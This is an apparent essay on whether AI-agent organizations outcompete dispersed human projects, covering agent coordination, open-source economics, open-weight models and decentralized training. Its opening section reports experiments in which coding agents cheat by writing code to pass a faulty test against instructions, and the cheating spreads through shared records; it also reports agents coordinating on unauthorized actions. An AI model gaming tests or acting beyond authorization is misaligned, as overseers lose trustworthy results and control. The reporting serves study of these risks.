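If an organization's agents all pursued one objective, none of them would betray it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments involving 20,111 agents to test how they behave when they can see each other cheat.

Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty and would fail correct code. An agent could submit correct code, report the faulty test, or cheat by writing code just to produce the answer the test expected, which the instructions forbade. When agents worked alone, 7% of them cheated.

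Other agents worked in teams that shared a record of their members' submissions and whether the system had accepted each one. Among agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work. One accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9% to 86% for the older GPT-4.1, but only from 17% to 58% for a version of GPT-5.6.

Cheating spread among AI agents even when the cheats were caught. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who saw those cheats in the record went on to cheat. Some agents working alone cheated without seeing an example: 30 of 68 did so after reading one sentence that said code passing the visible tests is accepted, compared with four of 68 who hadn't read it.

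Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, with one agent in each that always cheated and 64 that never did. Each agent could see the previous round's code from six neighbours. On the first problem, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% within three rounds. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

Some of the findings are more reassuring:

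- *Warnings helped.* In one experiment with a single cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody objected, 12 did after an honest agent posted a warning, and two did after a second warning. Warnings were much weaker once the system had accepted the cheat, when 82% of agents still cheated after reading one.
- *The habit didn't always last.* Agents who had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on their next problem (70% against 32%), but the difference mostly vanished when a fresh agent took over from written notes. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.
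- *One model never cheated.* Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid mentions another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than a rival from OpenAI, so the ranking of models may depend on the setting.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. The experiments therefore show how cheating spreads more clearly than how often it would start in a real company. The best remedy may be an ordinary one, such as choosing a model that doesn't cheat, fixing the tests, or keeping rejected work out of the shared record.

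The shared record lets agents build on each other's work, but Patel's perfect sharing of knowledge would presumably spread bad habits just as well. Copies of one model that read the same record tend to react alike, so whatever corrupts one may corrupt most of them, whereas an opponent has to win over strikers or rebels more or less one by one.

Agents can also coordinate well without being loyal to the organization. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, has pointed out that agents who cooperate well can work together toward the wrong goal. In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents that were meant to work separately coordinated on actions that nobody had authorized.

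### Copies with the same blind spots

Copies can also be wrong together without cheating. Suppose a reviewer misses 20% of the serious bugs in a program. If three reviewers make their mistakes independently, only 0.8% of the bugs will get past all three. Now suppose the reviewers are copies of one model, and half of the bugs each one misses are bugs the model can't recognize. About 10% of the bugs will then get past all three copies, and 10% would still get past a hundred copies.

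Liu uses the term "pseudo-diversity" for the appearance of many opinions where there is really only one. Copies of the same model may debate at length and agree, but their agreement proves little because each started with the same mistaken belief. Liu expects debate between agents to scale poorly unless they have different models, tools or evidence. Mixing models doesn't fully solve the problem. When Azhar and Warren earlier blended several models' answers, only about a quarter of the good ideas that had come from a single model survived.

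Open projects get some variety without anyone planning it. For example, nobody had assigned Andres Freund to look into the oddity that exposed the xz backdoor. An AI-staffed organization would have to create such variety on purpose, perhaps by giving its agents different instructions and letting some of them follow their own leads.

Using copies of one model also makes blind spots easier to correct. An organization that discovers one can retrain the model and correct every copy at once, whereas a firm would have to teach thousands of people individually, and a dispersed project can't retrain its volunteers at all. How serious a weakness shared blind spots are therefore depends on how quickly the organization finds them, and asking its own agents is a poor way to find them because they all have the same ones.

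### How far today's agents are from the threshold

The most direct estimate comes from the philosopher Toby Ord, who analysed how the performance of agent swarms grows with their size. In his main example, reported by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 475*, four agents needed about twice as much computing as one agent to do equally well. Each of the four did about half as much computing as the single agent, so by working at the same time they could finish in about half the time.

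More generally, Ord found that using ten times as many agents is worth about as much as giving one agent three to five times as much computing. The value of a swarm therefore grows as the number of agents raised to a power between 0.48 and 0.68. Imas and colleagues treat this power as an estimate of today's coordination, y*, which puts current agents well below the threshold of 1. With the φ of 1.75 from their example, the best team size would be between two and five agents, but that range shouldn't be taken literally because the value of φ is invented.

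The range is also no better than what economists find in human research teams, where people duplicate each other's work and get in each other's way. Ord had hoped for a lower number, which would make it less likely that AI systems could rapidly improve themselves.

Brown's account of recent breakthroughs points in the same direction. In *Noam Brown*, Patel (2026) interviewed him about agent swarms that September, soon after OpenAI's 10,000 agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. Brown said that using many agents deserved at most 10% of the credit for that result and that most of it belonged to a very capable general model, as 许 reported in Chinese in *88小时抵一个人思考4000年*. Imas and colleagues cite him as putting the figure under 10% for recent breakthroughs in general. They also report that OpenAI's researchers find it hard to train agents to work together, because the agents easily settle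 into working separately. Brown's figure is a judgment rather than a measurement, but he works on these systems and would have good reason to promote them.

Swarms can still be useful, because a measure of computing ignores time. If the power is 0.5 and still holds for very large swarms, which is a big assumption, 10,000 agents could finish in one day what would take a single agent 100 days, using 100 times as much computing. Few groups of volunteers could do that. When it matters who finishes first, such as when finding a security flaw before someone exploits it, a rich organization may be willing to pay for the extra computing.

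Observers disagree about how long the limits on coordination will last. The business professor Ethan Mollick used to think people would have to design organizations of agents carefully, much as they build companies. In *The Dot and the Swarm* (Mollick, 2026), he says he was wrong and that organizing work is "just one more thing AI can learn to do". In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (Naam, 2026), the writer Ramez Naam doubts that large swarms will bring dramatic gains in ability. Clark expects the returns to improve as developers learn how to get agents to cooperate. Mollick and Naam could both be right if agents become good at organizing themselves but still get in each other's way.

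On present evidence, AI agents have not crossed the coordination threshold. Below it, a single organization of 10,000 agents produces no more per agent than hundreds of small teams that use the same agents, unless it owns better models, more computing power or private data. Those advantages can be large, but they come from wealth, not from being a single organization. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's argument for centralization also depends on coordination being very valuable, so it is weaker while agents coordinate this poorly.

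The evidence could go out of date quickly. Ord could analyse only published results, and the leading companies have stronger models that they haven't released. Imas and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely measure how output grows as they add copies of a model while holding the computing per copy fixed. Ordinary benchmarks test one agent at a time, so an improvement in coordination that carried AI past the threshold might not show up on them.

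## What dispersed people gain when they have AI too

Small teams can compete with a large organization of poorly coordinated agents if they have access to the same agents, and many people outside the big companies now do. Agents have made these people far more productive individually, but have also weakened some of their reasons for working together.

### What one person can now build

Miguel de Icaza started the GNOME desktop for Linux and now maintains SwiftTerm, a library for adding a command-line terminal to an app. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, de Icaza (2026) estimates that about 80% of the pull requests he gets involve AI. Maintainers used to answer complaints with "patches welcome", knowing that few users could write a patch, but now users send them. The early AI fixes he found in other people's copies of his code hid symptoms and weren't worth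 merging, but over the past year most have been roughly right.

In von Hippel's example, the factory had the yellow circuit boards and the developers knew how to program the robot. An AI agent can supply much of the developers' knowledge, so a user who runs into a problem can now often fix it too. De Icaza treats each patch as proof that somebody hit a real problem, and he finds this a better guide than his own list of ideas. Before reading a patch, he pays for Claude and ChatGPT to review it, and they often find design flaws that would take him hours to trace. He is one experienced maintainer of a fairly small library, so this might be harder for a project the size of Linux.

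Engineers have also rewritten very large programs almost alone with AI. Jarred Sumner describes in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026) how Claude translated Bun, a tool for running JavaScript, into another programming language. Bun had about 535,000 lines of code, and the translation took 11 days with one engineer supervising. Engineer's Codex reports in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (November 2026) that GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent in about three and a half months, producing more than 800,000 lines. One engineer did most of that work with a team's support, and put the AI bill at about $120,000.

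These engineers had corporate backing, and Bun belongs to Anthropic, which makes Claude. A rewrite is also unusually easy to check, because the old program shows what the new one should do.

Hobbyists have had similar success with video games. In matching decompilation, people write source code that compiles to exactly the same program as the original game, so a computer can check the result. A moderately large game used to take several people years. Koebler (2026), in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*, reports that recent models have made this work far easier, and that mostly working AI-written clones of Adobe's creative programs and Microsoft Office appeared within a few days in October 2026.

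Cheap clones of Office and Photoshop should remove one of the main barriers to Linux on desktops. But the legality of these clones is unclear, and offices also want to exchange documents without trouble, as Munich's city government found after it switched to Linux.

### Less reason to join

Decomp.dev, a website that tracked the progress of game decompilations, announced on 15 October 2026 that it was closing. Its administrator, known as Encounter, accepted that AI speeds up the work, but wrote that "the community aspect of decompilation has been broken". People had been copying half-finished projects, completing them with AI and releasing the results without contributing to the originals. Encounter called these copies "hostile forks".

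The game decompilation site had shown each project's progress as a percentage, which motivated people when every fraction of a percent took effort. Encounter now saw people spending money on AI just to raise the number. According to VGC's *One of the biggest game decompilation sites is closing* (2026), Encounter also complained that many people releasing these games didn't understand the code, although learning how the games worked had been a main purpose of the hobby.

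Someone who just wanted to play an old game on a new computer is probably better off. The volunteers who wanted to learn, or to solve hard problems with other people, have lost more. This is one site in an unusual hobby, but the same incentive exists for any program that people used to write together.

Suppose a program takes 1,000 hours to write and ten people want it. If they share the work, each spends 100 hours writing and another 60 learning the project's conventions, discussing changes and answering reviews. Joining therefore takes each person 160 hours, compared with 1,000 for working alone. If AI agents cut the writing time by 95%, working alone takes 50 hours, but joining takes 65, because each person still spends 60 hours on coordination in addition to five hours of writing. Joining is then faster only if AI also cuts those 60 hours to under 45.

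Maintenance is still a reason to share software, since somebody has to fix a program when a flaw turns up or the systems around it change. But AI is making private maintenance easier too. De Icaza offered a small, tested fix to Godot, an open-source game engine, and disclosed that he had used AI. Godot rejected it under its rules. The fix was one of 60 to 80 improvements his team had made in its own copy, or fork, of the engine. He says the team keeps such patches there because AI has made maintaining a fork trivial.

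Contributors are better protected against bad leaders when a project is easier to fork. But when a team quietly makes its own fork, its fixes don't reach anyone else, and nobody outside checks its code. A stranger is also less likely to discover something like the xz backdoor by chance when every team runs a slightly different version.

### Maintainers with their own agents

Some maintainers have also found that they need outside programmers less. *PRs NOT Welcome* (MacManus, 2026) describes two projects, Flue and tldraw, that refuse pull requests from outsiders, partly because AI usually wrote them. Flue automatically closes each one and turns it into a problem report or a discussion. Its maintainers then have their own agents write whatever code they want.

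Vercel, which develops the widely used open-source AI toolkit AI SDK, had more than 1,000 open issues and almost 800 pull requests by late June 2026. It set up a team of agents: one reproduces a reported bug, another fixes it and a third reviews the fix. Four weeks later, Vercel said that the agents were writing 25–35% of the changes it merged and closing 70–80% of issues. The share of merged changes is the more informative figure, because an issue can be closed without solving the user's problem. Lars Grammel, a Vercel engineer, said his team had learned which kinds of bugs its own agents fix reliably, but has to check a stranger's agent from scratch.

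This is a sensible response to the flood of poor contributions, and users can still report problems. But Flue has given up much of what Benkler meant by peer production. It resembles a small firm that publishes its code and listens to its customers.

AI hasn't always reduced participation. *From Conversation to Contribution* (2026) cites earlier research in which GitHub Copilot brought more people into open projects, though combining their work also took longer. Agents that do the whole job may have a different effect from an assistant that helps people write code.

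### Who pays for upkeep

AI agents use open-source packages heavily when they write software, so an open project can gain users while losing contributors. Koren, Békés and colleagues (2026) built an economic model of this in *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source*. In vibe coding, an agent chooses and assembles the packages, and the person who asked for the program may never learn which ones it used. Maintainers often earn money or reputation when people read their documentation, report bugs and ask about paid services, but an agent's user does little of that.

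In the model, AI makes software cheaper to build, which encourages new open projects, but it also reduces the reward a project earns per user. If that reward comes only from people who deal with the project directly, and a share v of use goes through agents, the reward falls to 1 − v times its old level.

With v at 70%, AI cuts development costs by about 12% and the reward per user by 70% in the model. Koren and colleagues calculate that the supply of new projects would hold up only if the reward fell by about 11% or less. Their formulas and preferred values imply that the number of shared packages would drop by 70% and users would be about 36% worse off, even though AI makes each package roughly 50% more useful. If only developers used AI and everyone else still visited the projects, the number of new projects would rise by about 16%.

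Downloads of Tailwind, a toolkit for styling web pages, have kept rising, but its creator, Adam Wathan, reported that visits to its documentation had fallen about 40% since early 2023 and revenue by close to 80%.

The model's pessimistic result depends heavily on where developers' rewards come from. It leaves out people who write a program because they need it themselves, and its main version leaves out employers who pay for the work regardless of how people use it. Koren and colleagues calculate that if agents' users contribute nothing, about 84% of the reward would have to come from sources that don't depend on direct use. The Linux kernel probably meets that threshold because companies pay most of its developers, but a package whose only maintainer lives on consulting probably doesn't. The paper doesn't measure a decline in the number of open projects, so it is more useful as a warning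 about small packages than as a forecast for open source.

Koren and colleagues suggest that AI companies pay maintainers according to how often agents use their packages, much as Spotify pays musicians. AI companies already meter usage closely, so this is technically possible, but maintainers would depend on a few large companies for their income.

### Renting the tools

Peer production relied on tools that contributors already owned. Someone with an ordinary home computer could edit Wikipedia or compile Linux, and Microsoft couldn't buy its programmers much better equipment for writing code. But people rent the best AI models from a few companies, which can raise the price, refuse a customer or keep their strongest model for themselves.

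The alternative is an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached an open model's score. The research group Epoch AI makes a similar comparison using its own index of many benchmarks. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares how long a task models can complete, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares their ability to find and exploit security flaws. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

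| What the test covers | Date | How far behind the best open-weight model is |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, Raschka | December 2026 | 93 days |
| General ability, Epoch AI | Average for January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Length of task | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Furniture assembly | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Cyber capabilities | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

These figures may be too optimistic. *How far behind are open models* found that the gap is almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones, though some of the difference may come from testers using hosting companies that run the open models badly. The comparisons also leave out companies' unreleased models.

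A lag of a few months matters more when progress is fast. The length of task that closed models can handle has been doubling every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lag means they can do tasks about 1.7 times as long as open models can. If the doubling time fell to two months, the same lag would mean tasks 4.6 times as long. Mozilla found that the task length for open models was doubling faster, every 3.9 months, and at that rate they would catch up within a year. But Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the gap widened slightly between October 2025 and May 2026.

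Hierarchical organizations build these models. The top model in Raschka's ranking, Kimi K3.1 Pro, comes from the Chinese company Moonshot. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. In August 2026, eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, had open weights, and Chinese companies had built seven of the eight. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases, and none included the training-data information required by the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI.

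Users can keep an open-weight model permanently and adapt it to their needs, but they can't continue its development as programmers can with a fork of Linux. If companies stopped releasing new versions, the old ones would still work but would fall steadily further behind.

Running a model takes money too. On the index that Mozilla used, the best open model was three points behind the leader, the best that fits on a single server was ten behind, and the best that fits on a single graphics chip was 23 behind. Most people will therefore rent the strong open models too, but they can choose among competing hosts. That limits what any one host can charge, even though DeepSeek raised the price of its model's output by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6 in August.

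### Training a model over the internet

Volunteers could in principle train models themselves. Companies train them on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results over very fast connections. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculated that using the same method over typical home connections would take 5,000 years for a model the size of DeepSeek v3. Researchers get around this by letting each participant train alone for a while and then share a compressed summary of what changed. This makes the model somewhat worse. Extrapolating from small tests, Epoch estimated that a run spread over 10,000 participants would need about six times as much computing for the same result.

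In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) trained a 72-billion-parameter model this way and let anyone join. A program tested participants' updates on small samples of data, gave higher scores to updates that reduced the model's errors, and chose which to include. It also scaled down unusually large updates so that no participant could dominate the result. Checking therefore took little effort and one saboteur could do little harm, two of the conditions that helped Linux.

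But each participant needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which together cost several hundred thousand dollars. The model performed about as well as Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, which came out in 2023. The run took about 5 × 10²³ operations, by the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter for each training token. Epoch roughly estimates that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took a thousand times as many.

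In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters in 40 days on 330 contributors' machines. Most had consumer graphics chips, so ordinary people could take part. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times without stopping the run, which was 63% as efficient as training in a data centre. Each machine held only a slice of the model. The designers see this as a way for contributors to keep the value of what they make, but it also removes the protection that Linux contributors have, which is that they can leave with a complete copy. Pluralis, the company behind the project, ran the program that decided which machines could join.

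The computing used to train models over the internet has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with about fivefold for the largest models. Epoch calculated that internet training would catch up in five and a half years at these rates, but doubted that they would last. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, had enough power at its peak to train a model on the scale of GPT-4 in 100 days. The Bitcoin network, whose members get paid, runs on about $30 billion of equipment, enough for a much larger model than any that existed in 2025. So internet training probably can't catch up with volunteers alone, and Epoch thought it unlikely to catch up this decade.

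Other open efforts depend on donated computing power. In September 2026, Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* announced what it called the largest open training run in history, with public code, experiments and logs. The foundation of Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, and his wife Lori donated the computing power.

The same methods can also help the biggest companies. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) notes that a company can use them to train one model across several distant data centres, and Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a possible 10-gigawatt training run spread across a dozen sites.

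### Whether wide access makes up for a head start

If AI agents remain available to almost everyone, a leading organization might gain little power from having slightly better ones. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has developed this view the furthest. In *My techno-optimism* (2023) he argued for "defensive acceleration", or speeding up technologies that make it easier to protect people than to attack them. His example was Switzerland, whose mountains helped it stay independent and leave a lot of power with its cantons. Better vaccines, air filters and provably secure software might have a similar effect. In 2025 he criticized *AI 2027*, a scenario in which one company's AI takes over, for assuming that the leading AI's powers would grow enormously while everyone else's defences hardly improved.

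The main difficulty is that defence often depends on the weakest link. If the leader's model can find security flaws six or seven months before open models can, its owner could exploit those flaws in the meantime. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes that users can remove an open model's safeguards, so wide access also helps attackers. Buterin's proposals are strongest where a defence works whatever the attacker knows. An air filter stops a new virus as well as an old one, and a program proved free of a certain kind of flaw stays free of it however clever the attacker is. Most of the world's software has no such proof, though AI could make these proofs much easier to write.

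Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect a lead in AI to turn into power slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they distinguish what a model can do from how far people have changed their work to use it, and argue that work changes only as fast as institutions do. They also think that limiting AI to a few trusted parties would make society more fragile, because everything would depend on them.

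Their point about institutions is convincing for hospitals and courts. It is weaker for an organization staffed by agents, which has no habits to unlearn, and for results that nobody has to adopt. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, for instance, needed only a computer to check it. Their argument about fragility is stronger because it doesn't depend on slow adoption.

*The Coasean Singularity?* (2025), by the economist Peyman Shahidi and colleagues, returns to Coase's question of why firms exist. If an AI agent can find a supplier, compare offers, negotiate and draft a contract for a few cents, people may no longer need a firm to avoid those costs. A thousand independent specialists could form a team for each job and dissolve it afterwards. Agents might also help with strikes and boycotts by quickly finding 600 people who will each join if the others do.

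But AI also makes management easier, as the telephone did, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect management to gain more. Shahidi and colleagues themselves warn that agents could swamp markets with offers, much as agents have swamped maintainers with patches. Someone with a weaker agent may also get worse terms. Easier bargaining therefore seems most useful to people who trade with each other and least useful to those who must bargain with the company that supplies their agent.

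Others think the organization with the most computing power and the earliest access to new models will stay ahead. Even if every model were public, an organization with a thousand times as many chips could run a thousand times as many copies, as well as more experiments, and could train larger models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that Anthropic spent over ten times more on computing in a year than the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. A company could also use its newest model, before anyone else has access to it, to help build the next one. Davidson and colleagues worry about an extreme version of this, in which a small group has sole access to much better AI.

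An organization with far more agents would keep a large advantage even if the extra copies got in each other's way. If Ord's estimates held at that scale, putting a thousand times as many agents on one problem would be equivalent to giving a single agent about 30 to 110 times as much computing power. The organization could also avoid most of the waste by giving its agents a thousand separate problems. Everybody else can't easily pool their chips to catch up. By Epoch's count, the largest data centres had less than 2% of the world's AI computing power in late 2025, but a few large companies own much of the rest.

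The richer companies' lead hasn't grown much so far. At release, Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in November 2026. Poorer developers have kept up partly by using their chips more efficiently, and *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) found that open models can now do many of the coding jobs that made Anthropic rich. If having a better model already let its owner pull steadily away, the lag should be growing. It may still grow as AI takes over more of the research, and these figures would miss any lead held in unreleased models.

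A lag of two to six months matters more in some contests than in others. People choose a web server or an encyclopedia over many years, so a rival gains little by getting there a few months earlier. In a battle, or a race to find a security flaw or patent a drug, a few months may decide the outcome.
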